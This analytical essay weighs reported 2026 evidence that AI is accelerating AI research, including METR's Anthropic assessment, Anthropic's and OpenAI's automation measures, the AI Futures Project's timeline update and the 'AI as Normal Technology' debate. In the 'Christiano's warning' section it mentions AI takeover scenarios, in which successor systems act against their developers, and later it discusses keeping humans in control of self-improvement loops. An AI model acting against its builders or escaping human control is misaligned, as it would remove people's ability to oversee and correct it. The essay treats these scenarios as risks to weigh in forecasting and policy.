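Patel predicts that AI will do for AI research what it did for mathematics. By late 2026 there was also evidence from inside the companies. METR published findings about Anthropic on 5 November, and OpenAI published new figures on its own research on 18 November. Both are relevant to the indirect version of the argument, in which AI only has to become good enough to speed up its own development.

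### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

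The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI, which also covers models the company has not released. METR found that AECI has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included the models of all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR offers two explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would make its later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' scores distort the comparison.

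Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up, and that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

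Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its main conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers speed up. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also removed reasons for the 80 percent figure, so readers have to trust METR's judgment on that figure in particular.

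METR could publish so few scores that more than one explanation fits them. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart without METR's trend lines and found that the points also fit quite well with a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that a single jump could explain the public models but argues that the unreleased ones rule it out. If dprkay is right, progress has still sped up, but part of the past year's gain came from a move to a bigger model that Anthropic can't repeat every year.

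### A threshold in Anthropic's own rules

Whether the true figure is just below or just above 2 also matters to Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Anthropic reaches this threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause.

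In its public risk report of August, Anthropic called the speed-up from AI significant but put it below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

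METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who took no part in METR's assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met that threshold.

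Anthropic could have reasons to overstate or understate the figure, since fast progress appeals to investors and a figure above 2 triggers the company's own rules. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) notes that the company sped up while its head, Dario Amodei, was calling for AI development to slow down.

The result surprised many people who follow AI closely. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Yet six weeks before the assessment, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz had expected something like METR's result and thinks anyone who changed their mind because of it should have done so months earlier. As with Go, the earlier estimate was public but drew little attention until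 someone outside the company confirmed it.

### Doubling progress and doubling a researcher's output

To double the pace of progress, AI would have to make researchers much more than twice as productive, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

AI improves because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better algorithms. Faster research speeds up only the second. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the two contribute about equally. If the split is exactly equal and computing power keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace, because (1 + 3) / 2 = 2.

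Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas for better algorithms. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. The rate of discovery then rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour. The table applies both steps.

| Pace of overall progress | Pace of better algorithms | Speed-up of researchers |
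|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3 times |
| 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 6 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

Making researchers twice as fast therefore raises the pace of progress by only about a fifth. The table also shows how imprecise METR's estimate is. If AI caused all of the acceleration, the range of 1.3 to 3 would mean that researchers work between about 2.6 and 25 times as fast.

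Cotra's own estimate is that AI would have to make researchers 4 to 9 times as fast to double the pace of progress, a range that allows for some uncertainty in the first step. She then raises the figure to perhaps 10, because easy discoveries run out sooner when progress is faster, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. She asks readers to picture each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Having ten times as many researchers would help less, because they would have to coordinate and would often get in each other's way.

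The result depends heavily on how much labour matters compared with experiments. If labour has a weight of two thirds in the formula instead of a half, tripling the rate of discovery takes about 5 times as much labour, while a weight of one third raises that to 27 times. Whitfill and Wu studied four AI companies and found that the historical data aren't enough to determine how well labour substitutes for computing power.

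Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly 12-fold speed-up from internal models, which fits the calculation surprisingly well. But such reports are weak evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) criticized the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no.

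A twelvefold speed-up also requires that the tasks AI hasn't sped up took at most a twelfth of a researcher's time, or about 8 percent, before AI arrived. Meetings, waiting for training runs and deciding what to do next could easily take more than that. The figure is more believable if staff mean that AI now does many additional things, some of which they would never have bothered to do themselves.

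Kwa tried to infer the speed-up of Anthropic's researchers from the growth in how much code they produce, which avoids asking people how productive they feel, but warned that others at METR disagreed. A reader replied in the discussion that if half of the job was never coding and AI can't shorten that half, even instant coding can only double the amount of finished code. A larger rise would then mean that AI is also shortening the rest of the job, or that programmers are writing code they wouldn't have thought worth writing before. Another commenter favoured the second explanation, at least for product development, where faster coding lets a team test more ideas but the team finds good ones about as often as before.

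### What Anthropic and OpenAI measured

In September, Anthropic had published a more direct measure of how much work AI does. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces it as a way for the public to see how far AI is building its own successors. The measure uses a scale that Epoch AI proposed. At Level 0, people do a task without AI. At Level 4, AI leads, doing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At Level 5, AI works entirely without people.

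According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at least a collaboration between people and AI, but none of it had reached Level 5.

Anthropic drew up about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents of July 2026, and sorted them into 378 narrow categories. Claude investigated how staff carry out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned a level for how much of the work AI does. A consistent bias in these levels would shift every month's figure in the same direction, so it would matter less for the trend. The trend could still mislead if Claude assigned higher levels merely because the records mentioned AI more often.

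OpenAI instead looks at how often its agents finish a task without help. In September, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise less than its measures of activity because research has many bottlenecks.

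OpenAI's November report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026) but subtitled "The jagged frontier", shows how uneven the agents' abilities are. The figures here come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Time the task would take a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

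Success also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code OpenAI uses to run its models for users. A company can't remove people from a process when agents fail at an essential step three times out of four, but it can move those people to that step.

The two companies' figures are compatible even though Anthropic's sound more advanced. Anthropic counts Claude as leading a task even if a person supervises and corrects its work, while OpenAI counts a success only if nobody has to step in. Both sets of figures rose quickly during 2026 but cover only about half a year.

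### The AI Futures Project's update

Five days after METR's assessment, the group behind *AI 2027* made its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. At that point, a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only even odds of it arriving before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

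Using METR's two main numbers, they estimate that if progress is about twice as fast and AI accounts for 80 percent of the speed-up, AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. That is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own forecasting model had put the chance of a speed-up of that size by November at less than 4 percent.

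They then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher will arrive:

| Method | Date | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line for "research taste" | July or September 2027 | the recent pace of progress |
| Exponential for staff's own estimates of their speed-up | mid-2028 | self-reports |
| Extension of Anthropic's automation levels | late 2027 | shares published for 2026 |
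| Speed-up of research per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 | how fast that ratio has been rising |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | some time in 2027 | the assumption that better software alone causes an explosion |
| The group's full model, filtered | February 2027 | METR's estimate for November |

Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run. The method assumes that this skill will keep improving at the recent pace. It gives two dates, one that allows for uncertainty in the inputs and one that doesn't. Both leave out any further speed-up from automation, so they would be too late if AI helps more and more. But there is no established test of research taste. When Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design new evaluations, which takes some of the same judgment, the best results were only borderline.

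The second method takes staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work and extrapolates them exponentially. According to the paper, staff may overestimate the speed-up, but an exponential may also underestimate how fast it will grow.

Extending Anthropic's automation levels is the clearest case of drawing large conclusions from very few data points. The two published shares are 1 percent in February and 26 percent in August. A straight line through them reaches 50 percent in February 2027 and 90 percent in late 2027. A sigmoid with a ceiling of 100 percent, the usual shape when one technology replaces another, reaches 50 percent in October 2026 and 90 percent in early 2027. Both curves fit both points exactly, but they reach 90 percent about ten months apart. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the chart and concluded that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027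 and could be close to automating it fully by the end of that year.

The share at Level 5 was zero in every month, so neither curve shows a trend there to extrapolate. A superhuman researcher would have to work at that level, so the method depends on the assumption that AI will soon go from leading a task under supervision to doing it alone.

The fourth method tracks how much faster research gets with each extra point on the index, and assumes that this gain per point keeps rising in a straight line. It gives December 2027 if staff's reports are accurate, and July 2027 if AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, because the whole speed-up would then have happened within twelve months. So the less AI contributed in the past, the earlier the forecast date for it to take over. A gap in the records for 2025 therefore moves the forecast by five months.

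Davidson's model assumes that the returns to research effort are high enough for better software alone to sustain an intelligence explosion. Under that assumption, it predicts superintelligence in about a year, but it provides no independent evidence for the assumption.

For the last method, the group ran its full model many times with different settings and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. The median date among those runs was February 2027. In the typical run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 is slower than the growth in most of the runs it had kept before.

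Filtering like this is a standard way to update a model, but here it discarded more than 96 percent of the most aggressive version's runs. When an observation is that unlikely under a model, the model may have flaws that changing its settings cannot fix. The authors looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion. They had published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted these would undermine the main conclusions.

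The dates agree fairly well, but nearly all of them depend on data from one company over about a year, so they are not six separate pieces of evidence. METR's estimate had the most influence on the authors' final forecasts. If the true speed-up is 1.3, which METR would not find surprising, AI's share of it is about 1.24. That would be unsurprising given Greenblatt's earlier expectations, and it would remove most of the reason for the update.

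The size of the speed-up also doesn't show that it will feed on itself. Suppose AI went from not speeding up research at all to speeding it up tenfold over the past year, while Anthropic's models gained 22 points on Epoch AI's index or 29 on Anthropic's own. The average speed-up per point would be 8 to 11 percent, below the roughly 15 percent that Cunningham and colleagues estimated a self-sustaining loop would need. The forecast therefore depends on the effect per point having risen during the year, as Cunningham's team thought it had, and continuing to rise.

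Mowshowitz usually expects fast progress, but he doesn't go as far as the group. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 below 50 percent, though not far below, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the normal expectation. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to such a researcher existed by the end of 2028.

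### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano's reaction drew attention because he had argued with Yudkowsky for years that AI progress would be gradual. In November 2026, he gave three days of talks on the state of AI and recorded a long interview with Dwarkesh Patel. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the interview, Christiano thinks AI is on course for very rapid progress very soon and that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. He wants companies to pause until they are much better at security and at alignment, which means making AI pursue the aims its developers intend.

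This fits Christiano's earlier view better than it may seem to. He had expected a stage in which AI is only mediocre at improving itself, and a company whose progress has doubled roughly matches that stage. Yudkowsky had expected the stage too, but thought it would be very short. If Christiano's warning is right, the two men were closer on timing than either expected.

The scenario of an AI takeover within six to twelve months is also a warning about what could happen. It would require a superhuman AI researcher to arrive near the early end of the AI Futures Project's range, its successors to become far more capable within months, and those successors to act against the people who built them. No trend line measures whether they would act that way. Someone can find the scenario unlikely and still agree with Christiano that it is likely enough to justify a pause.

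### Naam's comparison with OpenAI's and Google's data

Two weeks after METR's assessment, Ramez Naam argued that these forecasts rest on benchmarks that greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. Naam converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR time horizons and compared them with figures OpenAI and Google had published about tasks inside their own companies. For the same models at 80 percent reliability, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario implied horizons more than 110 times as long.

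The gap was larger still with the best model available on 1 September. The index implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times Naam's estimate for OpenAI and 177 times his estimate for Google, so his estimates were about 12 minutes and 9 minutes respectively. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either forecast implied.

OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check. If the tasks in the two groups typically take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, one can fit METR's formula to the two rates for each month:

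| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 80% figures agree well with Naam's, but they are less certain than the 50% figures because they lie far outside the range of tasks in the data. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. This is slower than METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months but faster than its long-run figure of seven. So on OpenAI's own tasks, agents quickly improved at succeeding half the time, but their 80% horizon hardly grew.

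In an addendum to his essay, Naam discusses three objections, one of which is that the index may not be the ideal measure. Converting the index into hours assumes that the earlier relation between them still holds at scores where METR has few tasks. METR's own result for GPT-6 Astra suggests an 80% horizon of only about seven to ten hours, which is still 35 to 50 times as long as 12 minutes. The conversion therefore explains why Naam's largest ratios are so large, but it doesn't explain the ratio of 33.

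GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have about the same score on the index. This weakens another objection, that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, since such a lead would explain little of the gap. But nobody outside Anthropic can rule out that its unreleased models are much better at real research. Naam blames the company for this, and calls it irresponsible to expect AI to double the pace of progress soon while publishing less detail than OpenAI.

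The third objection is that some of the tasks may be impossible. An employee might ask an agent to fix a fault that lies in another team's system, or to implement an idea that can't work. Benchmark designers normally leave such tasks out. Suppose 15 percent of internal tasks are impossible, whatever their length. An agent has to succeed at 94 percent of the possible tasks to reach 80 percent overall. With the slope METR usually finds, this makes the 80% horizon five times shorter, but the 50% horizon only a third shorter. If more than 20 percent of tasks are impossible, no agent can reach 80 percent.

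The growing gap could come from a changing mix of tasks, but not from a fixed share of impossible ones, which would shorten the horizon by the same factor every month. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work. People hand over harder problems as soon as agents solve the easier ones, which holds down the success rate even while the agents improve. METR's benchmark avoids this because every model gets the same tasks.

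The two measures may also be based on different kinds of worker. METR bases its horizons on the hours needed by people new to the project, who can take 5 to 18 times as long as experienced staff. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its experienced researchers, this difference alone could account for most of the gap, and together with a moderate share of impossible tasks it could account for all of it.

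These replies are a better defense of METR's measurements than of the forecasts. Predicting when AI can take over research at OpenAI requires knowing how well it does OpenAI's own tasks, with their unclear instructions and dead ends, compared with the people who work there. Measured that way, the horizons are hours or minutes, and Naam is right that nobody should substitute the benchmark figures for them. His argument about the pace of progress is weaker, because two measurements seven months apart are as short a series as any the AI Futures Project used, and the 50% horizon grew quickly between them.

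### Delegated tasks and faster progress

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who posts as aisnakeoil, objects to a different step. In September he responded to Anthropic's chart of automation levels, which some readers had taken as a sign of a coming intelligence explosion. He says that delegating tasks to AI is not the same as automating them, that automating tasks does not automate the whole process, and that automating the process does not necessarily speed up progress. He also says that faster progress does not amount to recursive self-improvement, and that recursive self-improvement does not amount to an intelligence explosion.

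Narayanan's main evidence comes from software engineering. A year earlier, many people had expected that once AI wrote nearly all the code, output would explode and programmers would become obsolete. Many companies have since reached that point. They release software somewhat faster, but they still need programmers, and it is unclear whether users are better off. Narayanan expects the same when AI leads nearly all research.

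He also thinks people can hand AI exactly the work they can specify as a task. The remaining work falls between tasks and is hard to write down as an instruction, such as noticing that a result looks odd or that two teams are solving the same problem. On this view, even Level 5 on Anthropic's scale would bring no sudden change, because it seems to describe full autonomy within each task rather than an AI that builds its successor.

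Across science, individual researchers have by most measures become more productive while collective progress has slowed. Narayanan suspects that AI makes this worse, because researchers who all use similar models come to have similar ideas. He adds that people end up pursuing their own productivity instead of real progress, because they can see productivity immediately but can judge progress only in retrospect.

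METR's assessment, published more than a month later, is the best reply to this argument. METR looked at the results as well as the work that went into them, and found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast. Patel is also more optimistic because AI research, unlike most science, has scores that show within days whether a new model is better. If METR is right about the cause, delegating tasks has already led to faster progress at Anthropic, which Narayanan had warned readers not to assume would happen.

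But the reply covers only progress that benchmarks can measure. METR limits its finding to well-specified tasks, which Narayanan expects AI to do well. If models improve twice as fast at these tasks but no faster at the work between them, Anthropic's index will show the pace of progress doubling, even though humans remain as much of a bottleneck as before. OpenAI's results are consistent with this. Its agents do well at monitoring training runs but badly at writing the code that serves users. Their 80% horizon has also grown slowly, which matters because an agent that fails unpredictably needs a person to supervise it.

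Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Anthropic also removed the analysis behind this conclusion, so outsiders can't tell whether METR examined the kind of bottleneck Narayanan has in mind.

Narayanan wants that human bottleneck to last. He argues that people need to be involved at enough points in the whole process to stay in control of it, though they don't need to check every task. He therefore thinks governments should regulate the fully closed loop, in which AI develops AI without people, before they regulate computing power or superintelligence. OpenAI has said that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe. But a company that found its staff were slowing its research the most would have a strong commercial reason to reconsider waiting.

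## "AI as Normal Technology", the rival forecast

Narayanan's objection to Anthropic's chart is part of a wider forecast. He and Sayash Kapoor, also a Princeton computer scientist, set it out in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027* appeared. They predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They expect AI's abilities to keep growing, perhaps quickly, but think benchmark curves can rise steeply for years while work changes slowly. They have since written in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that whether a new model is impressive or disappointing is therefore not evidence for or against their forecast.

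### Methods, applications and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish AI methods, such as language models, from the applications companies build with them and from adoption, in which people and organizations change how they work. Benchmarks measure progress in methods, and that progress can be very fast. For example, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because developers couldn't let unsafe cars practise freely on real roads.

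An application can fail even when its method looks good in tests. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so part of its apparent accuracy came from the doctors' own diagnoses.

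Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of adoption is the electrification of factories. Owners gained little at first, when they replaced the central steam engine with electric power but kept the gears and belts that carried power to each machine. The large gains came about 40 years after Edison's first central power station, when owners rearranged whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan draws a parallel with the "drop-in" AI workers that Aschenbrenner and others expect.

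Forty years may be too long an estimate for AI. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) notes that steam raised productivity only after 1830, while computers took much less time to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that adoption is speeding up. In a survey from August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, within two years of the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached only 20 percent after three years, but they cost far more than a chatbot. Most people in the survey also used AI rarely, and it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. If AI makes those hours 25 percent more productive, the whole workforce becomes 0.125 to 0.875 percent more productive, the range Narayanan and Kapoor cite. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of their essay, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI a normal technology.

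### Eight times the code

Software engineering is a good early test because programmers adopted AI quickly and few regulations restricted them. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution* (2026), some developers had given up traditional programming by February 2026.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, cite a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, which found that AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30 percent more software releases. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is because AI speeds up writing code but not deciding what to build, testing the result or taking responsibility for it. Studies from before AI agents found that developers spent 9 to 61 percent of their time coding.

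These numbers are consistent. If AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, output rises by this factor:

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

With k at 8 and output up 30 percent, s is about 26 percent. Even if AI wrote code instantly, output would rise by only 36 percent. This calculation rests on two doubtful assumptions, that every line is useful and that releases stay the same size. In another dataset of programmers working with agents, only 44 percent of the agents' code ended up in the programmers' saved changes.

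The same formula shows how slow change could become fast. The table assumes that AI does its share of the work instantly.

| Share of the work AI does | 26% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, compared with no AI | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times | 10 times | 100 times |

If AI gradually took over the deciding and testing as well, output would grow modestly for years and then rise sharply. We would therefore expect a 30 percent gain at this stage whether or not Narayanan and Kapoor are right about later stages.

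"AI as Normal Technology" replies that the human share won't shrink towards zero. Once AI can make a decision, every company can delegate it, so that decision no longer gives any of them an advantage, and people move on to harder ones. But this assumes that people will always be better than AI at some of the harder decisions, which is the point in dispute. The paper also replies that law and custom can keep people accountable for software however capable AI becomes. This second reply is more secure because it doesn't depend on AI's limits, but societies would have to choose to keep people accountable and enforce that choice.

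### Jobs, surveys and revenue

The employment figures mostly fit gradual change. Narayanan and Kapoor report that Federal Reserve economists found coding jobs in the United States still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than they would have without AI, which adds up to about 9 percent fewer jobs over three years. The estimate leaves out the self-employed, so some of the missing coders may have started their own businesses. Other occupations have also outlasted early predictions that they would disappear. In a July 2026 talk, published in AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan pointed out that the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable, although machine translation came close to human quality nearly a decade ago.

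Layoff notices contain almost no sign of AI. New York asks companies that announce mass layoffs whether automation was a reason. By late May 2026, only the coffee company Nespresso had said yes, for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers laid off in the state. Companies may prefer not to report automation as a reason, and the notices don't cover jobs that companies never filled.

A *Harvard Business Review* survey of more than 1,000 executives is harder to fit into the theory. It found that 21 percent had made large job cuts in anticipation of AI, and only 2 percent because of AI they had put to use. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as evidence that executives believe the hype. But it also means that people lost jobs before any AI could do their work, so AI can affect employment before it is adopted.

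Survey estimates of AI use vary widely. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. *AI as Normal Technology* cites an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. Most of that gap probably comes from whom the researchers asked and how they worded the question.

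Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1 percent of users tried one on a given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically. They see this as an example of how slowly models are turned into products, but a single release removed most of the obstacle.

Revenue growth is the evidence that fits gradual change worst. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew almost fivefold in 2025, to $30.4 billion, or about 0.1% of the American economy. Three more years of fivefold growth would bring it to $3.8 trillion, more than a tenth of the economy. Unless revenue growth slows a great deal before the end of 2028, AI will have spread far faster than electricity did.

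### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the usual idea of superintelligence. They argue that nobody can measure intelligence on a single scale, least of all across species, although popular diagrams place mice, humans and future AI along one rising line. They think the important quantity is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. People today have nearly the same brains as their distant ancestors but vastly more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. In their view, AI is another such tool, so the fair comparison is between AI alone and people using AI.

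"AI as Normal Technology" grants that a human partner adds almost nothing to a chess program, and explains this by the machine's speed, but it expects few real-world tasks to be like chess in this way. It predicts that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. According to the paper, chance limits how well anyone can forecast elections, and skilled people are already close to that limit.

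The AI Futures Project replies that size has no single scale either. A snake can be longer than a person and still weigh less, but a jumbo jet is clearly larger than a person. This is a good reply, because a system that beats the best humans in practically every field meets Bostrom's definition of superintelligence however one weighs the fields. The objection is a bigger problem for progress curves. An average score can rise steeply because of a few fields while others lag behind, so the curve doesn't show when AI will have passed people in all of them.

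The group adds that evolution had no reason to make humans nearly perfect forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that they never thought biology set the limit. In their view, forecasters get better through training, data and tools, including AI, so progress in AI improves human forecasters as well as AI ones. The prediction is therefore hard to test, because a human team that may use ever better AI can always match the AI working alone by copying its answers. A fair test would have to specify in advance which tools the team may use.

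### Adoption inside AI companies

The AI Futures Project's central reply is that hospitals and factories can take decades to reorganize without slowing down Anthropic or OpenAI. AI companies face little regulation, know the technology better than anyone, and can use a new model as soon as they have trained it. The rapid rise in the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads supports this. Narayanan answers that delegating tasks to AI need not speed up progress.

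He also argues that self-improvement would not automatically produce superintelligence, because the obstacles to it lie outside the laboratory. AI as Normal Technology cites medicine, where clinical trials can take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients. The AI Futures Project thinks learning from the real world is slow mainly because today's AI needs so much data, whereas a teenager learns to drive in a few months. That is persuasive for driving but less so for drug trials, which take years partly because researchers have to wait to see how patients respond. Better AI might still reduce the number of failed trials by picking more promising drugs.

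But a slow trial doesn't show that superintelligence is absent. An AI could be better than every medical researcher and still have to wait for the same trial results. The speed of adoption affects what AI does to the world, while the argument from the curve is about whether such an AI will exist. Narayanan's comments seem to allow for something like AGI within a few decades, and *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* argues that "normal" is then the wrong word.

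Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone can build AGI in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from use in the real world. If so, slow adoption also slows the growth of ability. Mathematics is evidence against this, since AI went from failing school problems to proving the Riemann hypothesis mostly by practising on problems that computers could check. Their argument could still hold for management or medicine, where the feedback comes from people.

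Some effects of AI don't depend on wide adoption. One criminal group with a model that can break into company networks could do great harm while most firms still used AI only to draft emails. Narayanan and Kapoor's timescale of decades therefore applies better to productivity than to misuse.

### Gaps that close

A forecast based on what AI can't do yet also needs a reason to think AI won't learn to do it. In 2021, models could write only short pieces of code, and a forecast that treated this as a lasting limit would have been wrong within five years. In his July 2026 talk, Narayanan said that language models seemed "nowhere close" to making the surprising connections between distant fields that lie behind great discoveries. The famous proofs that AI found between August and November may owe more to persistence than to the kind of insight he meant, but "nowhere close" now looks overconfident.

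He had better evidence on reliability. His team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only 5 or 10 percentage points. Reliability includes giving consistent results, coping with small changes, recognizing failures and avoiding irreversible damage. An agent with 70 percent accuracy is much more useful if it always succeeds at the same tasks, because if it might fail at any of them, a company has to check everything it does.

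This gap matters for Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast because it stayed open while other abilities improved. It may still close, since the record covers only two years and companies have a strong financial reason to work on it.

### What would count against each side

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint statement in Asterisk with three of the people behind *AI 2027*. The statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can, as well as top humans but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if companies develop and deploy such AI within a decade. They had already conceded that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

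The other side did not name an equally explicit test. Its three forecasters had median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, so a decade without it would be evidence against their view but would not refute it. Suppose they give strong AGI a 70 percent chance of arriving within the decade and Narayanan and Kapoor, who avoid giving probabilities, would say 5 percent. Its arrival would then be 14 times as likely on the forecasters' view, while its absence would be only about three times as likely on Narayanan and Kapoor's. The AI Futures Project has since made a prediction that can be tested much sooner, that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development.

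The two sides disagree less about the near term than their titles suggest. At a workshop in July 2025, members of both groups looked for short-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed and found none. They agreed that AI might beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They also expected that in early 2029 people would still do most jobs and AI would not be able to discover new science independently.

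The last of these predictions already looks wrong, at least if mathematics counts as science. Both sides made it, and AI reached that point more than two years sooner than they expected. The error doesn't refute either side, but it is more awkward for the one that expects slower progress.
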